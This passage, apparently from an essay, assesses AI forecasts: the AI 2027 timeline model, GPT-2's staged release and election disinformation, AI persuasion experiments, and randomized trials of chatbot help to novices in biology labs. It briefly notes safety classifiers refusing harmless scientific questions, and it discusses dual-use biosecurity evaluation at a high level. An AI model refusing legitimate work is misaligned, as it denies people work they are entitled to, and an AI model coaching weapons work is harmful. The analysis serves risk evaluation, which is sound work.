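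A physicist who writes as titotal took up the invitation in June 2025, publishing *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* after going through the code. One of the main objections concerned a version of the model in which the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the next doubling takes five months, the one after takes 4.5 and the one after that 4.05, and infinitely many doublings take only 50 months in total (5 ÷ 0.1). Under this model, AI could complete tasks of any length within about four years, whether it can now manage fifteen minutes of work or fifteen seconds. Such a curve gives an early date almost regardless of the data. Titotal also showed that a graph the group had circulated did not match its model's output.

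The group accepted some of the criticisms and disputed others. In December 2025 it released a rebuilt model, with an interactive version that lets readers change the assumptions and see how the dates change. Its forecast for the full automation of coding was several years later than the old model's.

But the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) then sharply shortened the forecasts. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the earliest forecast among them gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one of the leading companies.

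The group's forecast has moved by years in each direction, which partly justifies doubts about its usefulness and is a good reason not to plan around a single date. But a forecaster who never changed their estimate while AI went from handling short programming tasks to producing major mathematical proofs would deserve less trust. Because the group publishes its assumptions, critics can see which one changed the date and dispute it. Hubinger gave no model for his 10%, so readers can't examine it in the same way or tell whether he is the better judge, though he may well be.

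Publication also lets readers check some of the forecasts. By the start of 2028 it should be fairly clear whether AI has replaced the best human AI researchers. A 10% chance of extinction by 2036 can't be checked this way, because it also implies that humanity will probably survive those ten years. The update's forecasts are about capability, and even if they all come true, that would be little evidence about whether such systems will turn on people, or succeed if they do, the steps where Marcus and Davila Montenegro found the argument weakest.

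The companies could help most by disclosing the evidence on which the update depends. They know how much of their research AI does and how much faster it has made them, while outsiders have to estimate both. Some of those figures are commercially sensitive, but an auditor or a government institute could check them in confidence and publish a summary. Share offerings can require a little more disclosure. As Nolan noted, a company must describe the risks of its business to investors before it goes public, perhaps including existential ones. But a prospectus usually describes risks without the measurements a forecaster needs.

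## Machine-written propaganda, from GPT-2 to the elections of 2024 and after

One of the first big warnings about language models is now old enough to check. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text for a page or more while staying roughly on topic. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would hold back the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive language at scale. It feared misleading news articles, online impersonation, faked social media posts and automated spam. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was among those who signed the post.

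GPT-2 was feeble by later standards. OpenAI had picked the published samples by hand, and it reported that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. The model did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI therefore had evidence of a capability with clear limits, but no evidence yet that propagandists would want the model or that its text would persuade their readers. The company was fairly open about this. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and expected other researchers to reproduce the work. It also published a technical paper and a small version of the model, about 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review.

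*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the academic reaction as largely negative. Critics thought that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear while obstructing reproducible science. Mark Riedl, another researcher, called the announcement a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, which had done good work, made it look more impressive by withholding it, and got to talk about saving the world. Two years later, Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for what these critics were alleging.

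These complaints are somewhat at odds, since withholding a model that is nothing special can't harm science very much. But Riedl rightly pointed out that if a company says its model is too dangerous to release, outsiders can't test the model to see whether that is true. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that comparisons with Photoshop were inadequate because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

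### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI then released the model in steps. The version released in February 2019 had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model with 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI's first posts gave slightly lower figures for the three smaller ones.) Four research organisations studied the larger versions before their public release.

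By August, before the final release, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model of the same type more than five times as large. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the report that accompanied the final release, describes two replications by students. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that replication was feasible. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, had intended to publish his but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. By November OpenAI accepted that secrecy would no longer work, because it had already described the method and motivated people could repeat it.

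Two of the partners, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, tested how credible readers found GPT-2's writing. They had the model continue a real *New York Times* article, and a person chose the best of its attempts. In one group of readers, 72% judged the machine's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the newspaper. In a second study, they removed the human selection and asked readers to score credibility out of 10. OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Some readers noticed factual errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

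OpenAI cited the small gain from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the full model. It was measuring marginal risk against its own previous release, an approach with the weakness described earlier. The gain over the model that was public in the spring was 0.84, more than four times as large.

OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, and said that this was not good enough to use alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If a platform checks a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of each kind will flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 that people wrote. About five in every six flags are therefore wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, the number of human-written posts flagged falls to 990.

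To look for misuse of GPT-2, OpenAI monitored public websites and forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues reported that some users discussed misusing the model, mostly for spam and phishing, but that nobody seemed to be writing the code. These users showed little technical understanding, and their interest had faded by mid-May. The researchers thought press coverage of the original announcement had prompted the discussion. If so, the alarm about misuse drew potential misusers' attention to the idea.

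In this search, OpenAI could hardly observe states and other well-funded groups, which it thought were the most likely to have both the means and the motive for misuse. It knew that several governments had experimented with language models. "No strong evidence of misuse" was therefore an honest finding about amateurs, but readers could learn very little from it about intelligence agencies.

### What the delay bought

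If withholding the full GPT-2 model had been preventing a surge of propaganda, the surge should have started after November 2019, when anyone could download it. There is no sign that it did. This is only a rough test of whether the delay was necessary, but it makes it hard to argue that the restriction prevented much, though the extra months may have helped people prepare.

Staged release did let partners study the larger versions while OpenAI could still decide against publishing them. If it had published everything in February, it could not have withdrawn the model once thousands of people had downloaded it. In August the company said that the partners' findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plans. The evidence from those months, especially the credibility studies, was also much better than anything in the announcement.

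Publication allowed work that a closed partnership could not. In May OpenAI released about 250,000 text samples for each version and setting, so that researchers without a partnership agreement could work on detection. It later released the code for its detector, accepting that this would also help people evade it. Because the method was public, the students at Brown could show that withholding the model would not keep it scarce for long.

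OpenAI chose its own partners, which was a weakness. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral board decide who gets early access, because auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. Staging also fails if the model leaks. Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, but the model's weights leaked 12 days after the first stage, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Developers still kept using staged release, and Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 derives from it.

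### The elections of 2024

The fear came back stronger before the elections of 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk and said that AI was amplifying it. The same month, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the primary. The call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. PolitiFact reported that a street magician had made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, and that the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

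After the US election, Kapoor and Narayanan went through all 78 cases of AI use that the magazine *WIRED* had collected from that year's elections around the world. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they sorted the cases by whether anyone had meant to deceive, and estimated what the deceptive ones would have cost to make without AI. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, had openly used a copy of his voice to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that a video editor, a Photoshop expert or a voice actor could have done the job for a few hundred dollars at most. (One supposed deepfake turned out to feature a hired actor.)

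They also cited counts of "cheap fakes", which use ordinary editing or old footage. Among the false claims it documented about the US election, the News Literacy Project found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-made content. In India, somebody cut the word "not" out of a real speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, making him appear to predict his opponent's victory.

Other reviews reached similar conclusions. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, identified 16 AI fakes that went viral during the British general election and 11 during the French and European ones. VICE reported that the institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected the results. *Part V*, by the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, found no evidence in about 42 weeks of data that AI had harmed the US election. PolitiFact quoted the security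 expert Bruce Schneier as saying that AI had not driven two of the largest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, the stories about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief.

### What the counts could not detect

All these studies began with fakes that somebody had noticed. Journalists are much more likely to notice a false video of a president than to notice that a machine wrote a comment, a fundraising email or a message in a private group. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that the *WIRED* database might be missing many entries, though a similar list from the German Marshall Fund had only 133 entries. Brookings, which drew on an archive of submitted examples, likewise saw little widespread deception but said that only glimpses were available.

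This gap matters because OpenAI's 2019 warning was about text in large quantities, so an estimate of the cost of making one fake without AI doesn't address it. If a voice actor would have charged $300 for the Biden recording, AI saved the consultant $299, a trivial sum for a political campaign. If he had wanted a different recording for each of 10,000 voters, it would have saved him almost $3 million. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that AI contributed little to the fakes people found in 2024, but their method is poorly suited to finding campaigns that send each voter a different fake.

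Nor can a list of fakes measure what happened to votes. To detect a shift of one percentage point in a close race, a researcher would have to expose one random group of voters to the material and keep it from another. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual level of statistical confidence, each group needs about this many people:

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.01² ≈ 39,200

Nobody ran such an experiment on the deepfakes of 2024. Researchers found no evidence that AI changed the results of that year's elections. Large effects would probably have left some trace, but a shift of one percentage point is enough to decide many elections.

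Some of the harm may also not have involved deception. The political scientist Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan animosity. NPR (2024) quoted a view that AI had polluted the information environment until "people just started to give up". It also described how the Indonesian party Golkar had recreated the dead dictator Suharto on video to endorse its candidates. The video was propaganda, but a count of deceptions would leave it out because nobody could have mistaken it for a real endorsement.

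### Experiments on persuasion

The best evidence about whether machines can change political opinions comes from experiments. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK took part, and most of them talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers compared these participants' agreement with that of a control group.

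Training a model specifically to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it as much as 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added little. Models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination produced a shift of about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

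Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about issues, at least in the United States. In *Nature* the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues described an experiment conducted with about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effects were around 10 points.

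These results count against part of Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation for why AI propaganda had little apparent effect on the 2024 elections. They had argued that false information persuades mainly people who already agree with it, and that winning over the other side would be extremely hard with or without AI. The chatbots did shift the views of people on the other side, although they used a mixture of true and false claims. But the participants had agreed to take part, so the experiments removed a propagandist's biggest practical obstacle, which is finding voters who will spend ten minutes arguing with a stranger's chatbot.

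If a bot as persuasive as the pro-Harris one reached one voter in a thousand, average opinion in the electorate would move by 0.0039 points (3.9 × 0.001), far too little to matter. If a third of voters already used a chatbot and its owner secretly instructed it to favour a candidate, the same effect per person would move average opinion by 1.3 points. This is an extreme case, and regular users might notice the bias, but it suggests that the danger from persuasive AI depends heavily on who already has an audience.

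### The midterms of 2026

By 2026 AI had become an ordinary tool of American campaigns. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI by 4 September, with spending on them just under $80 million. Its researchers followed news reports, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer and looked for telltale images in the ads they tracked, so they described the total as an undercount. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported in October that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Final spending on AI-generated ads was $187 million, over 3,000 times the 2024 total, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. That implies only about $60,000 in 2024, so forecasters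 were right that campaigns would take up AI but expected it too early.

Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads, and Republicans then lost heavily. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas. PolitiFact had described one ad in which a lifelike Talarico appears to call Jesus "a radical feminist". Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use the technology.

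The results are a good reason to doubt that AI ads are decisive. They are weak evidence that the ads did nothing, because Talarico might have won by more without them, and other issues could easily have outweighed them. Campaigns also spend heavily on ordinary advertising, whose effect is small and hard to measure. A party could have tested its AI ads by showing them in some randomly chosen areas and conventional ads in others, and published the comparison.

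### Why the flood did not come

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that is the clearest example of what the company feared in 2019. Ahmed (2026) writes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Legitimate publications ran some of the stories.

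A few human writers could have produced 100 articles. The Iranians needed other publications' readers, and they reached them by deceiving editors. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that distribution limits propaganda more than production does. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation, that social context decides whether content catches on, and that influencers and consultants make their use of AI obvious because hiding it could get them into legal trouble and damage their reputations. The two explanations are compatible, and the New Hampshire robocall fits both. It reached people but apparently achieved little, and the penalties gave others a good reason not to copy it.

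OpenAI was therefore right in 2019 that machines would make convincing text very cheap. Its warning came early, since GPT-2 still needed a person to pick out its better output, and OpenAI was wrong to treat the cost of writing as the main constraint on propagandists. The claim was worth making and investigating, but it was overstated as a forecast of mass disinformation from GPT-2, or from its successors by 2024.

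The warning about machine-written propaganda may still prove more accurate than its critics expect. The persuasion experiments show an ability that GPT-2 never had, and the companies that run popular chatbots already reach a large audience. These companies can also see much more than OpenAI could in 2019, when it was reading forums for signs of misuse. OpenAI caught the Iranians because they were using its service. If they had run a downloaded model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no conversations to inspect.

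## Can chatbots help novices make biological weapons?

A chatbot can produce propaganda by itself, but to produce a biological weapon it would need a person with a laboratory and enough skill to act on its advice. In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that he saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems would supply the steps that people lacked the skill to work out, allowing many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Unlike the extinction statement of two months earlier, his warning included a mechanism and a rough date.

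The early evidence that chatbots can help novices make biological weapons was thin. In 2023, Emily Soice and colleagues described a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists information that an attacker might want. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the exercise had no control group using only a search engine, so it couldn't show that chatbots added to the risk.

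Two studies in early 2024 compared people using a chatbot and the internet with people using the internet alone. The research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to one of these conditions and asked them to plan a biological attack. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (P = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three). OpenAI tested 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students, giving half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. Accuracy was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies were small and scored written plans, but they found little evidence that chatbots of that generation helped much more than a search engine.

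### Benchmarks and precautions in 2025

Test scores then rose quickly, and in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Until then, a company could argue that its model was safe because it performed worse than experts. Companies could no longer argue this once models outscored experts, and no other argument for safety had replaced it.

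Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent in July. The safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous biological content. Both companies said they lacked definitive evidence that their models could enable a novice to make a biological weapon, but could no longer rule it out.

That is a much more modest claim than Amodei's in 2023, and it is hard to prove wrong, since a company with poor tests can truthfully keep saying that it can't rule something out. Better benchmarks would not have settled the matter, which required observing novices in a laboratory. By August 2026, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many of the existing tasks no longer gave useful information, although models were still improving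 on difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying biological sciences. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before learning which group they were in.

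The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff supervised safety but gave no technical help. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. These tasks were a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

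Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task. In the table, P is the probability of a gap at least as favourable to AI as the one observed, if AI made no difference.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only | P |
|---|---|---|---|
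| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 0.33 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 0.06 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.75 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% | 0.29 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of the other group, and this difference was significant (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks besides the main outcome and did not correct for the number of tests, which under a strict correction would require P below about 0.0125. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average.

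Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into smaller steps and found the AI group ahead on 21 of 22. (Active Site counts 16 of 17 in its plain-language summary.) This is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps come in sequence. A person who reaches a late step has passed all the earlier ones, so a single early advantage can show up many times in the count. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as with the internet alone, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is better as a guess about the size of the effect than as proof that there is one.

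The trial was unusually careful in other ways. Hong and colleagues registered the design before it began and the analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. After the trial ended, but still before they knew the groups, they lowered the pass mark for virus production to match what their own staff could achieve with the materials supplied. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues report that funders had no authority over the design, and readers can check the registered plan against the results.

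### What the forecasters expected

While the trial was running, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict its results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

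The virologists missed by the most. Their medians were 30% without AI and 40% with it, against 8% and 16% for the superforecasters. Virologists presumably find the work easy and forget how hard it is for beginners. But the ratio between their two medians was only about 1.3, compared with about 2 for the superforecasters, so they may have had the better sense of how little a chatbot would add. (With 17 virologists, I would not lean on this comparison is what a cautious statistician would say, and Parry and colleagues themselves call the differences between groups noisy.)

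These forecasts stop people from claiming afterwards that they knew the answer all along, and they show how much the result changed minds. Before hearing the result, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The new median was 0.2%.

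That revision is small for such a large miss, but it is reasonable, because the outbreak could come from a laboratory accident as well as an attack, and an attacker would need to do much more than the three core tasks. For the same reason, the forecasters said that even if 25% of participants in a future trial succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, their estimate would only about double, to 0.7%.

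### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

Very few participants finished, so the main result is much less informative than you would expect from a study of 153 people. The internet group had five successes. Under the test that Hong and colleagues used, 12 successes in the AI group would have given P = 0.064 and 13 would have given P = 0.041. So the AI group needed 13 successes out of 77 (16.9%), more than two and a half times the internet group's rate, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

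A real but smaller benefit would often have gone unnoticed. Five successes and 71 failures are odds of 0.070. If AI doubled those odds, the true success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12.3%, and Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would detect that only 36% of the time. If AI tripled the odds, the rate would be about 17.4%, and the trial would still miss it 27% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, each group would need about this many people:

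n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 250

The researchers planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, based on pilot work. A trial with about 75 people in each group would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference, but the tasks proved much harder than expected.

The trial rules out the large effect that many people predicted. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 in favour of the AI group, well short of the 15-point gain that the median forecaster predicted. AI could still double the internet group's rate, since a difference of that size falls just within the interval.

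The null result is strong evidence against the claim that the chatbots of mid-2025 would let large numbers of beginners build viruses. It doesn't contradict what Anthropic and OpenAI said that year, because a trial that can't exclude a doubling can't rule out meaningful help either. The trial only partly tests Amodei's 2023 warning, which covered mid-2025 to mid-2026, because it took place at the very start of that period. AI had not supplied novices with all the missing steps by then, and the trial can't show whether it had done so a year later.

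### Knowledge and hands-on skill

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, appeared in the same month as the Active Site trial and seems to contradict it. Its novices worked entirely on computers. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience typically did one longer task each. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with the internet alone. On most of the tests with expert scores, the novices with AI outscored the experts.

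The most likely explanation is that the models already outscored experts on these questions, so novices could do the same by copying their answers. The novices often scored lower than the models did alone, so they were not using everything the models could provide. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It also seems fair to object, as the commentary *Novice Uplift?* does, that most of the tasks were too harmless to reveal much about weapons, except for one set of virology tasks. The fourfold gain is good evidence that chatbots can give novices an expert's answers, but we can infer little from it about what novices could then make.

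*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested practical skill in a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable to AI about 26% of the time. The paper reports that after a second attempt the totals were four of five with AI and three of five without it, but its description adds up to only two in the internet group.

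Staff at Los Alamos also helped volunteers who got stuck, so the pilot is a poor guide to what people can do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should aim for rich description instead of statistical significance. They usefully observed, for example, that an earlier version of the chatbot kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. But a government deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know roughly how much the model helps, which a study of ten people can't show.

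The pilot was so small that its result is compatible with Active Site's. The pilot's task was also much easier, and a chatbot may help more with a short, common procedure than with a long sequence in which one mistake ruins the whole attempt. Active Site's participants with AI did best relative to the others in cell culture, a routine procedure for which chatbots gave usable step-by-step instructions.

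Biologists often say that the real barrier is tacit knowledge, or know-how gained only by practice. Some of Active Site's evidence supports them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any chatbot, probably because videos can demonstrate hand technique. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less confident that it was helping, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped. People who used AI more did no better in cell culture than those who used it less.

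However, 55% of the novices managed cell culture with only the internet, although it was supposed to be something people learn from a mentor. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience to protect the public, since the simplest forms of misuse would need only basic laboratory skills.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) was a new analysis of the participants' transcripts and notebooks. It showed that bad advice had caused some of the failures blamed on a lack of tacit knowledge. The analysis looked at DNA assembly, the one task on which the AI group had done worse. Before starting the practical work, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a list, a computer task that takes no manual skill. The original paper had counted 56 people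 in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them, about one in five, went on to succeed, so poor manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

But many of those 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about double the earlier figure. People who choose correctly may also be better at the hands-on work, so 41% is probably too high for everyone else. If it held for all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, perfect advice would have produced about 25 successes instead of 12. That would be 32% of the group, compared with 18% in the internet group.

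### Novices and trained biologists

Some critics think trials of novices test the wrong people. They argue that people with biology degrees ask chatbots more precise questions and catch more of their errors than beginners, who have to learn everything, including how to notice when a chatbot is wrong. On this view, chatbots should enable trained people to do something dangerous before they enable novices to, so trials of novices could keep giving reassuring results until well after that had happened.

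There is some evidence that chatbots help trained biologists more than novices. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the biologists gained more than the students did. In a test that Anthropic reported in 2026, PhD-level biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though the graders did not consider any plan fully workable. The worrying cases that Anthropic has found among its users also involve trained people. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five that the company disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for risky biological research. Such research can have legitimate purposes, so the cases don't prove that anyone intended harm.

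Novices are still worth testing because they vastly outnumber trained biologists, and the fear since 2023 has been that AI would give many more people the ability to attack. A chatbot may also add little to the danger posed by a trained biologist who could already do the work. The people to worry about most are probably in between, with enough training to use the advice but not enough to manage without it. Active Site found no sign that prior experience affected how much AI helped in cell culture, but its participants all had so little experience that this is weak evidence about graduates.

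The critics appear to be right that nobody has published a laboratory trial comparing trained biologists with and without AI. METR gives three reasons: experts are harder to recruit than students, success at new research is harder to define than success at a standard procedure, and the work needs closer oversight because the results could be dangerous.

### Can a trial keep up with the models?

Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. Companies released four new frontier models while the participants were in the laboratory, and the AI group got access to two of them partway through. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but Active Site's trial took four people more than a year. The results of such trials are therefore easy to dismiss as out of date when they appear.

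That objection is right about the models but not about the rest of the trial. People had disagreed about how often novices would succeed with the internet alone. The trial found a rate of 6.6%, which will change slowly. The transcripts also remain useful because researchers can put the novices' questions to newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. The mid-2025 models also coped much worse with the badly written questions that beginners tend to ask.

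EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found newer models were better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a complete piece of engineered DNA from start to finish. This need not conflict with the SecureBio analysis, because choosing the right pieces from a short list is easier than designing the whole thing. But it suggests that a new trial might not show a dramatic improvement. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected only slow improvement, predicting that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

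The most recent large trial tested planning rather than laboratory work. In July 2026 Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, reported on 527 people with little relevant training who wrote attack plans in four fields, 139 of them in biology. Some had only a search engine, some had an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

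The model's help made no material difference in biology, and the only clear benefit was in radiological weapons. Amazon then retrained the model, strengthened its filters, and reported that the problem no longer appeared in a repeat test. But the threshold for "material" was demanding. The improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear in both new and revised plans. A modest benefit in biology could have fallen below that threshold. The experts were also estimating what would work, since nobody carried out the plans.

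To deal with the delay, METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. Each new model would still get quick tests before release. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which the companies or governments could afford, and adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there. METR considers skilled staff scarcer than funding.

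This plan suits models that run on a company's own servers, because the company can tighten their safeguards after a bad result. Open models can't be recalled, so a trial six months after release would come too late for the company to fix any problem it found in the copies people already have. The case for testing open models before release is therefore much stronger.

The delay is also the best argument for the precautions of 2025. Good classifiers take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to prove the danger won't have one ready when it's needed. METR, which helped run the trial with the reassuring result, still recommends building safeguards early. But classifiers hinder legitimate scientists when they refuse harmless questions. Companies could publish how often this happens. Without that figure, it is hard to judge whether the precautions are a small burden for scientists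 as well as for the companies.

### What the researchers kept back

Hong and colleagues published their registered design, analysis plan and code. They also described the tasks in some detail, after an advisory board that included experts in virology and national security weighed the risks of publication and approved it. The board could allow this much disclosure because the trial used harmless materials. Hong and colleagues did not post the participants' conversations with the chatbots, and they do not give hazard as the reason.

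Readers had a partly mistaken explanation for nearly nine months because only people with the notebooks and transcripts could discover the error. The paper's figures on DNA assembly suggested that almost everyone had chosen correctly and then failed at the bench. SecureBio and RAND, which had both helped with the original trial, eventually found the mistake. It is reasonable not to publish conversations in which chatbots without safety classifiers coach people through virus production, but sharing them with several vetted groups at the start would probably have exposed the problem sooner.

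Gupta and colleagues withheld more, naming neither the biological agent in their scenario nor the model they tested. Naming the agent could help an attacker, but it is harder to see how naming the model would, especially after Amazon had fixed the radiological problem. Without the model's name, nobody can connect the result to a product or check the fix. The company reports that contain most of the evidence on this subject have similar gaps. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2025 review of what AI developers publish about their chemical and biological tests, which found that no report met its full standard.

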